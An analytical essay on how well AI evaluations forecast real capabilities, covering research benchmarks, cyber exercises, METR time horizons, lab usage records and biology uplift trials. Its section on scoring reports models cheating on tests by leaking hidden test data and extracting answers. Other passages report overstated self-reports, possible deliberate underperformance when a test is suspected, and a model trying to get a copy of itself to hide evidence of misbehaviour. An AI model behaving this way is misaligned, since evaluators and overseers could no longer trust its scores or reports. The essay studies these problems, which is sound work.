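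*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The models designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model. The paper compared the results with the best attempt at each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as those attempts. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

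Both results can be true because choosing good experiments is only part of inventing a method. TasteVal gave the model a predefined task and a separate agent to do the programming, so the model only had to use its experiments well. In Epoch AI's test, the model first had to find an idea worth pursuing. An agent that efficiently tests the wrong family of ideas can do well on a test like TasteVal and badly on one like Epoch AI's.

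The human standards also differed. TasteVal's experts worked on assigned tasks, whereas the method in Epoch AI's test had already succeeded and was probably one of the better results in a field where many other researchers tried ideas that failed. A model that falls short of that method isn't necessarily worse than a typical researcher with the same budget. The models differed too, so some of the contrast may reflect Opus 5.5's greater ability.

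Epoch AI also found that the models' write-ups overstated their results. This matters for long plans because an agent has no reason to repair work it has judged successful. In open-ended research, the agent has to find its mistakes without automatic tests to expose them.

A forecaster who treated TasteVal's trend as the trend for all of AI research would probably predict full automation too early. Epoch AI's test can't yet show how much too early, because it doesn't provide a series of comparable scores. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their gains don't show how much they had improved at inventing one.

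### Exercises in computer security

Hacking also requires long plans, but it gives much clearer feedback, since an attempt to enter a system usually either works or doesn't. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on simulated company networks where an attack requires dozens of linked steps. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the institute found that each generation of models got further than the last with the same computing budget, and that models also got further with larger budgets. The newest of those models was from February 2026, and none completed the longest exercise. In April, the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed it in three of ten attempts.

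These exercises are closer to a real danger than an exam on computer security, but they still leave out important obstacles, such as active defenders on the simulated networks. A forecaster who took success on them as a sign that attacks on well-defended companies had arrived would predict those attacks too early. Testing with a small computing budget makes forecasts later, because a determined attacker might use much more computing than the testers did.

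AI agents also appear to be further ahead in cybersecurity than in research judgement. OpenAI decided that Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity about two months before METR published the results in which METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. This difference fits the view that models learn long tasks fastest where feedback is quick and clear. It also means that no single forecast date for "long plans" would be right for both skills.

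### Models that game the scoring

Agents sometimes raise their scores by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with its standard agent software. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

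The measured horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | none given |

The lowest and highest estimates differ by at least 4.6 doublings, which is more than 16 months of progress at the latest rate. METR didn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

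Undetected cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, so the forecast date is too early. METR searches for it with language models and keywords, and several people then review the suspicious attempts. Counting every detected case as a failure can cause the opposite error, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Finding a weakness in a test environment is also a skill that would help an attacker, so giving these attempts a score of zero may discard useful evidence for forecasts of hacking.

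METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. It based this partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend. That is reasonable for judging the risk of one model, but a forecaster can't use the conclusion to confirm that the trend has continued, because the conclusion partly relies on the trend. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

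Developers can also distort the results, less noticeably, by training on the kinds of tasks METR uses. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR published descriptions of the tasks in HCAST, which supplies most of its tasks lasting between one minute and 16 hours. Many of those lasting 1.5 to 3.5 hours are security puzzles or machine-learning problems, and METR's original graph included only 14 tasks in that range, by the essay's count. A developer could therefore raise its model's time horizon a good deal by training on a few topics. Forecasts based on that horizon would then predict the ability to carry out long plans too early. They would not necessarily predict hacking ability too early, because the training could produce real skill at hacking.

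### Models that suspect a test

If a model detects that it is being tested, it might deliberately do badly, for example to avoid restrictions that a high score would trigger. Its measured capability would then be too low, and the forecast date for dangerous capabilities would be too late. This error is especially worrying because the model might perform normally in use, under safeguards based on the low score.

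Researchers check for deliberate underperformance partly by reading models' written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI-assisted review of GPT-5's reasoning, which found that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of cheating, so it could detect at least some kinds of misconduct. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol a year later, it saw the model reason extensively about the test environment. That doesn't show that the model underperformed, and METR's published results don't estimate how much the horizon would have changed if the model had been unaware of the test.

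This check depends on models still revealing their intentions in writing. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI avoids training models against what they write in their reasoning, because such training could teach them to hide their intentions. But OpenAI had reported cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR says it could become more worried if later models show much less misconduct, because those models may have learned to avoid detection.

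## Records of AI use inside AI companies

Researchers at AI companies now give coding agents real tasks throughout the day, and the companies keep logs of the results. These logs largely avoid the problem of models that recognise a test, because nobody wrote the tasks to be scored. Many of the tasks have unclear goals or involve code that only insiders understand, so the logs show how often agents succeed at the messy work that METR's tasks mostly leave out. The logs provide no evidence about skills outside software and AI research.

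OpenAI and Google have published success rates from records of their internal AI use. Anthropic has published a different measure and let METR inspect its internal data. The OpenAI and Google figures suggest that forecasts based on benchmarks give dates that are too early, while the Anthropic evidence suggests that forecasts based on the long-run trend give dates that are too late.

### OpenAI's delegated tasks

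OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company uses an AI classifier to examine researchers' sessions with coding agents and judge whether each task succeeded. OpenAI groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and leaves out those with an uncertain outcome.

Omitting uncertain tasks could distort the success rate. If 40 out of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, the published rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The classifier may also misjudge some of the other tasks, especially if it relies on an agent's own account of its work, which Epoch AI found can overstate the results.

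OpenAI published newer figures in November, in a second *Research acceleration* report subtitled *The jagged frontier*. It had updated its method, so these figures can't simply extend the September ones. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
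|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Completing a task without intervention is a demanding standard. In the September report, researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Researchers may also correct an agent before it has a chance to recover, so some tasks may count as needing help when they didn't.

In September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is consistent with the October figures, because an agent can complete some tasks that take a person days and still fail at most tasks that take an afternoon when it works without help.

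Success also varied widely between kinds of work. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users). Part of the difference may be that watching a training run can take a person many hours without being difficult. A forecaster who applied one success rate to all research work would underestimate agents on some tasks and overestimate them on others.

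The records contain little evidence about planning, because high-level planning was a minimal share of what agents wrote in OpenAI's September data. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers interviewed for the November report criticised agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". The researchers said that people came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. Agents' research judgement may therefore be lagging behind their other skills without having reached a fixed limit.

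Usage figures are weaker evidence of ability. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October, 62% more than in September, but EconoTimes notes that a shift to more expensive models could explain part of the rise.

### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares these internal records with the horizons that forecasters derive from benchmarks. Naam takes a model's score on Epoch AI's capability index, converts it into a METR time horizon at 80% success, and divides that by the length of task at which agents inside the company succeed 80% of the time:

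ratio = horizon estimated from benchmarks / horizon estimated from company records

The Google figures come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. Naam also compares both companies' records with the horizon of the leading models on 1 September 2026 and with the forecast in the original *AI 2027* scenario.

| Source of the 80% horizon | Ratio to OpenAI's records | Ratio to Google's records |
|---|---|---|
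| Index score of the matching model | 33 | 41 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Index score of the leading models on 1 September | 133 | 177 |

Naam estimates the leading models' 80% horizon at 26.7 hours, or about 1,600 minutes. Dividing that by 133 gives an internal horizon of about 12 minutes for OpenAI, and dividing it by 177 gives about 9 minutes for Google. If the matched comparison uses the same internal horizons, the models' benchmark horizons in that comparison are a little over six hours.

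The matched ratios of 33 and 41 are the fairest comparison. Each is just over five doublings, so at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, a forecaster who treated benchmark horizons as horizons for real research work would be about a year and a half too early.

The error would be larger if AI performance on real work is also improving more slowly. Naam argues that it is, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark extrapolations predicted. OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check of this over a slightly longer period. The table below shows the results of fitting METR's logistic curve to the two rates for each month, assuming that tasks in the two groups take about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

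| Internal horizon | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% horizon hardly moved because success rose proportionally more on the longer tasks. This made the fitted curve flatter, so it predicts only a small gain on short tasks. But the 80% horizons come from extending a line through two points to tasks about ten times shorter than those at either point, so the 19-month figure is very uncertain. The 50% horizons are much closer to the data and grew only somewhat more slowly than METR's latest trend.

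If benchmark horizons doubled every 3.6 months throughout this period, the gap grew about threefold at an 80% success rate but only about 1.5-fold at 50%. Naam is therefore probably right that the gap is widening, but how fast depends heavily on the success rate chosen. A dangerous capability that requires reliable work would lag further behind the benchmark forecast than one for which a 50% chance of success is enough.

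### How much of the gap is real

One of Naam's three objections to the comparison is that the capability index may not be the ideal measure. Converting an index score into a time horizon adds error, but METR's newer tests give a similar gap without the index. In those tests, recent models have a 50% horizon of about a working week. At METR's usual ratio between 50% and 80% horizons, that corresponds to an 80% horizon of roughly 7 to 10 hours, which is 33 to 50 times the 12-minute horizon inside OpenAI.

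Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, in which case the records would understate what the best agents can do. Such a lead could explain part of the ratios of 133 and 177, which use the leading models from any company, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, which use matching models.

The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. Researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could do, such as fixing a fault in the wrong program, while benchmark designers try to remove such tasks. If, for illustration, 20% of the tasks of every length in OpenAI's records were impossible, excluding them would raise agents' October success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks from 46% to about 58%, and the rough 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 44. The ratio would fall by nearly two-thirds but would still be more than ten.

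The two horizons may also be based on different people's working times. METR measures task length by how long capable newcomers take, and they may need 5 to 18 times as long as insiders. OpenAI describes its estimate only as the time a human would take. If it means a researcher who knows the company's code, correcting for this difference would reduce a ratio of 33 between the horizons to about 2 to 7, but it wouldn't make the benchmark horizon more useful for predicting when agents could replace insiders.

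Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate. They presumably keep some that they expect agents to fail, so agents' success rate across all of the researchers' work would be lower than the published rates. As agents improve, people give them harder work, so success rates understate the improvement. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the share of individual Codex users who had submitted at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

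Sorting tasks by length doesn't remove this effect, because tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent succeeds at 60% of easy three-hour tasks and 20% of hard ones, and a new version succeeds at 80% and 40%. If the share of three-hour tasks that are easy falls from 80% to 40%, overall success rises only from 52% to 56%, even though the agent improved by 20 percentage points on both kinds of task.

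The records can also overstate improvement if researchers learn which requests suit an agent. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI itself warned that the figures don't isolate changes in capability. A controlled comparison would give the March and October agents the same sample of old requests, with the same instructions and no human help. Without that comparison, the records are better evidence of how often agents succeed at the work people now give them than of how fast the agents are improving.

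Several of these corrections, which could overlap, would shrink Naam's ratio, so the true gap is probably smaller than a factor of 33 to 41. Some gap probably remains, because METR also found that people judged agents' work more harshly than automatic scoring did. Forecasts are therefore probably too early if they treat a benchmark horizon as the length of research task an agent can reliably finish alone.

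### Anthropic's records and METR's assessment

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces an index of how much of the company's research is done by AI, rather than how often delegated tasks succeed. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was.

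By this measure, Claude "led" about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. It did none of the measured work fully autonomously. The Rundown AI notes that the index weights tasks by human working time, so 26% is not the share of tasks or a success rate. Claude rated its own role, which is an obvious weakness, although a constant bias in its ratings would distort the 26% figure more than the increase since February.

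METR's *Independent Assessment* examined whether this automation was speeding up progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

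METR's estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up, with a range of 1.3 to 3, applies only to well-specified tasks. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI capability index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), though other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration would be catching up. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration but had no controlled experiment to confirm this.

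METR's finding suggests that a forecast based on Anthropic's older rate of progress would predict gains on well-specified tasks too late. The finding can't show whether benchmark forecasts are right about other skills, because the index is built from benchmarks. Epoch AI gave a similar warning about its own finding that progress had accelerated since 2024, saying that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are hard to verify.

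Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's assessment, saying that the information could help competitors. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that the full case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. That is possible, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

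Anthropic had already struggled to say how much AI was speeding up its work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company said publicly in August that the speed-up was still below a factor of two. Its private estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

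That small difference matters because Anthropic has a warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Researchers were trying to predict when models would cross it, but even with internal data they couldn't be sure whether that had already happened.

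By contrast, Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds no significant acceleration of the company's AI research as a whole. It finds that some parts are becoming automated but that people remain involved. Google may have automated less than Anthropic, or its standard for significant acceleration may be harder to meet. Faster coding doesn't speed up research much if researchers then have to wait for computing power or decide which results to trust.

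### From a speed-up to a forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier based on METR's assessment. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. This is roughly when a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

They estimate that METR's findings imply that AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it was historically. Simple arithmetic gives the same result. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as it was historically and AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase, AI adds about 0.7 to the historical rate of 1.

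That was a surprise. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. All of them now think that one will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They reached this judgement after trying several methods:

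| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI increases their output | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of their own model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

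The last method uses a simulation of AI progress with many uncertain quantities. Lifland and colleagues run it with many combinations of values, discard the runs that don't match the estimated speed-up, and take the median arrival date from the rest. In the simulation, automated research speeds up later research, so the dates are earlier than a straight-line extrapolation would give. The forecast becomes later if the runs must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, because this rules out many runs in which AI's contribution was growing faster.

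METR's estimate is a sensible reason to move a forecast earlier, but it is weak evidence for a particular month. At the low end of METR's range, overall progress is 1.3 times as fast as before. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, AI alone makes progress only about 1.24 times as fast. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, so 1.24 would have given him little reason to change his forecast.

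The agreement between methods is also weaker than it looks, because several of them rely on the capability index, Anthropic's automation ratings or staff's beliefs about their own productivity. An error in one of those inputs could shift more than one date in the same direction. If few simulation runs match the new estimate, filtering makes the forecast depend on unusual combinations of values, even though the mismatch may mean that the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues tried to explain why their model had failed to predict the speed-up, but reached no strong conclusions.

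Naam's comparison is evidence against the assumption that progress on benchmarks will soon produce an AI researcher that can work without people. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents still failed to finish about two-thirds of the four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. If they improve steadily from there, February 2027 looks too early for such a researcher. But agents that need supervision can still speed up research, which could produce better agents sooner than the earlier records suggest.

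## Trials in laboratories and tests of robots

Company records cover work that an agent can finish on a computer. Laboratory work also requires physical tasks, so an AI model has to coach a person or control a machine. Researchers have tested coaching more thoroughly, mostly in biology, because governments and AI companies fear that models could help an untrained person make a biological weapon.

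### A written test of laboratory skill

The best-known text test of practical laboratory knowledge is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety published in April 2025. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Each question describes an experiment, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio dropped those that non-experts could answer by searching the web. The remaining 322 questions cover standard methods and leave out material that SecureBio considered too hazardous.

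Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. The earliest model to beat the median virologist was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, more than a year before the test.

Scores are low partly because the marking is strict. In the multiple-choice version, each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it selects all the true ones and none of the false ones. If a virologist has an independent 78% chance of judging each statement correctly, they would get only about 22% of six-statement questions right (0.78^6). With an 87% chance, they would get about 44% right, so a fairly modest advantage in knowledge can double the score.

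The answer key also favours models in one respect. Each answer is a consensus among several virologists, and SecureBio suggests that models do well because they have learned from advice across the whole field, while any one virologist knows only part of it.

Newer models outscore experts by a wider margin. SecureBio measured 52.0% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and about 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol in June (*GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*). Both outscored every virologist who had taken the test. Models that anyone can download do about as well. The AI company Reflection ran several of them on 107 text-only questions from a revised version of the test, and the best scored 56.4%, compared with 21.1% for experts (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

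The best score on the full test rose by about ten points in 14 months, which is slow for a text benchmark. Epoch AI found that most public multiple-choice tests of dangerous biology knowledge saturated quickly and named the virology test as an exception. Errors in the answer key may lower scores slightly, since SecureBio noticed a few questions on which models consistently gave a different answer from the key.

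AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) argued that the test was a reasonable proxy for useful ability, and that public models could already help people with practical laboratory problems. A written test can't show whether this is true, because it doesn't involve anyone doing an experiment.

### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind. The research nonprofit Active Site ran the trial between June and August 2025 and recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying a biological subject. Active Site randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Google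 and Anthropic. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They attempted five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that can't reproduce by itself. The researchers told them what to produce, but participants had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from judged the results.

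The main question was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group did so, and five in the internet group. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
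|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid | 82% | 78% | 1.05 |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.9 |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.5 |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.4 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, with a P value of 0.059. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in the AI group's favour would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, the difference in success rates was significant, at 79.7% for the AI group and 62.5% for the other group. That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because excluding people after random assignment can make the groups unequal, and because cell culture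 was one of several tasks the researchers checked.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies a beginner's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is more exploratory than the main comparison. It is still the best available estimate, and it is much more consistent with a small benefit than a large one.

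AI users also got further before they stopped. The researchers divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The probability that AI improved progress ranged from 81% to 96% across tasks.

The result surprised most of the specialists and experienced forecasters surveyed for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues.

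### The same models with the laboratory left out

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month, found that AI gave a much larger benefit on computer-based tasks. Fifty-seven beginners worked on questions and problems from eight biology tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, with up to 13 hours allowed for some problems. Participants who could use AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

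Both studies used models from the o3 and Claude Opus 4 generation, so better models can't explain the difference. The two intervals narrowly miss overlapping, but the ratios measure different things. When 55% of the control group succeeds, as in cell culture, the ratio can't exceed about 1.8. That limit didn't apply to cloning or virus production. A fourfold benefit would have raised the success rate for virus production from 12% to nearly 50%, but the actual rate was 18%.

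The difference between test and laboratory results probably has more to do with how participants had to use the model's answer. On a multiple-choice test, a beginner can raise their score by copying the answer without understanding it. In a laboratory, they have to carry out the instructions by hand and notice when something looks wrong. Zhang and colleagues also found that the models alone often scored higher than beginners using them, so beginners weren't getting the full benefit of the models even when they only had to answer questions.

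The computer study is fairly small, and ten of its participants did all the written tests, alternating between working with and without AI. Some also found answers online to questions from two public tests. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a fourfold difference. The study is good evidence that text scores predict how well beginners with AI will do on other text tests, which is a much narrower claim than saying the scores predict laboratory skill.

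### Why good answers didn't become finished experiments

Biologists often blame a lack of tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. For example, an experienced technician can see that cells look unhealthy before any instrument shows it. The participants' ratings support this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because a video can show a technique. AI users also lost confidence in the models' helpfulness between weeks two and eight, while people without AI grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

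But the pattern across tasks is almost the reverse of what we would expect if tacit knowledge were the obstacle. The researchers had expected beginners to find cell culture hard because it depends on careful handling and a trained eye, yet more than half the control group managed it, and AI seemed to help most with this task. Cloning, which AI didn't improve, is partly desk work. Participants had to analyse DNA sequences and pick matching materials, and the models often got both wrong. AI users sent in their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but their requests were no more likely to be correct.

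SecureBio and the research institute RAND later examined the participants' conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports that the models often gave incorrect advice, so tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. In their comparison, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way of joining them, while a 2026 model got both right.

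If wrong advice was the main obstacle, beginners should do better as models improve, and laboratory results would follow text scores after a delay that might already be shrinking. If beginners mainly lacked manual skill or the ability to observe accurately, better answers would help little. The reanalysis suggests that wrong advice was the main obstacle in cloning, but it shows only that a newer model answered one question correctly, and nobody has shown that beginners would have completed the task with that model's help.

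Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. The trial gives their argument some support, since 55% of complete beginners taught themselves cell culture from the internet in eight weeks. But more than nine in ten failed to complete the three core tasks, even in a laboratory that somebody else had stocked and equipped.

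Hong and colleagues suggest that the way test questions are written is another cause. An expert who writes a troubleshooting question has already done much of the troubleshooting, by noticing the relevant observation and describing it in the right terms. A beginner may not know that the colour of a liquid matters, and so never mentions it. Beginners are also worse than experts at spotting a wrong answer. SecureBio replies that the same models can keep teaching people the basics until they reach the problems on the test, which virologists think a person is most likely to fail without guidance. The trial measured how far beginners got this way in 156 hours with the models of 2025.

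Participants may also have used the models badly. Some hardly used AI at all, and 40% never uploaded a picture, although most of the virology test's questions include one. Yet people who used AI more were not clearly more successful at cell culture. This comparison is weak evidence either way, because participants who were stuck may have asked more questions.

### What the trial could have missed

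Only nine participants finished, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect on the full sequence. Active Site had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. Hong and colleagues later calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the share who finished from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the share to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect but poor evidence against a moderate one.

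An average across participants can also hide the results of the most capable people, who matter most. If success at cloning had been unrelated to success at virus production, about 3% of the AI group and 2% of the internet group would have managed both. The actual shares were 5.2% and 6.6%, so success was concentrated in a few capable people. An attacker is more likely to resemble them than to resemble the average volunteer, or to have had some training already. The trial included nobody with real laboratory experience. People with that experience might gain more from AI because they can tell good advice from bad.

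A trial that pays everyone to attend also doesn't show whether AI would lead more people to try. AI Frontiers argues that spreading expert knowledge to hundreds of millions of users raises the risk by orders of magnitude. That argument depends on knowledge being the only thing most people lack. Still, a model that made a project seem feasible could increase the number of attempts without changing the success rate, and the risk depends on both.

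The participants typed messages to the models and uploaded pictures. Hong and colleagues think beginners might benefit from interfaces better suited to demonstration, such as augmented reality that overlays instructions on what a person sees. A model given video of the work could in principle detect a mistake the user didn't know to mention. The trial included neither, so its results may understate what the same models could do with a better interface.

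Other features of the trial made success easier than it would be for an attacker. Participants didn't have to find a laboratory, buy equipment or obtain materials, and they could attempt most of the tasks separately instead of carrying one product from start to finish. Hong and colleagues also simplified the cloning. The completion rates are therefore probably higher than they would be in a real project, but the trial doesn't show whether AI would help more or less with the parts that were left out.

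The models have changed most since that trial. Participants began with o3 and its contemporaries, and GPT-5 arrived when the trial was more than halfway through. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have been published. The other public trial in a real laboratory is older and much smaller. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot in which Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no lab experience tried to make common bacteria produce a test molecule. The pilot had about ten participants, and the difference between those with and without AI was not statistically significant.

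One reason for the gap is that newer models replace the ones being tested before a trial ends. In reflections published by METR (2026), one of the trial's researchers recalls that four new leading models came out while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. The researcher proposes running such trials about twice a year and using the results to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model. That would also give forecasters a second data point. With only one, they can estimate how far laboratory results lag behind text scores but not whether the lag is growing.

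A forecaster who expected models to help beginners substantially once they outscored the median virologist would have picked February 2024, which was too early by roughly 18 months at least. In August 2025, beginners still showed no large benefit, even though models by then beat nearly every virologist. The error could prove much larger than 18 months, or only slightly larger if the 2026 models' better advice works as well in the laboratory as it does on paper.

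### Work for people who already know the laboratory

Trained scientists can do the lab work themselves and use the model for ideas. OpenAI worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, to have GPT-5 improve a cloning method over several rounds of real experiments. GPT-5 proposed changes and revised them based on the results, and the method became more efficient. A few months earlier, beginners had gained nothing from AI on cloning, though their task was different. The GPT-5 work was also a single demonstration on a simple system chosen by the developer, so it can't replace a controlled trial. Still, it suggests that forecasts based on text scores are less premature for skilled users than for beginners.

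Models are still much weaker at deciding which experiment to do. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) has 20 tasks built from the records of real laboratories working on drugs and genetics. The agent sees everything the scientists knew at the time and has to choose the next step. Answers are scored on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 40.5%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they already had the necessary knowledge.

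Astra scored 98% on the research-level problems in FrontierMath, so its skill at mathematics was a poor guide to its judgement about experiments. Some of the contrast arises because Reilly and colleagues, at the biology company Gamow Labs, reworked tasks that a model passed too easily, which lowers scores. An agent could also lose marks for proposing an experiment as sensible as the one the laboratory chose. With 20 tasks and one attempt at each, the 95% interval for Astra's score is 34% to 48%.

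Even reading results is harder than text tests make it look. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks with raw laboratory data. OpenAI created it because existing tests use charts and images selected for scientific papers, whereas daily laboratory work is full of failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. A forecaster who relied on scores from tests that use published charts and images would therefore expect reliable laboratory assistants too early.

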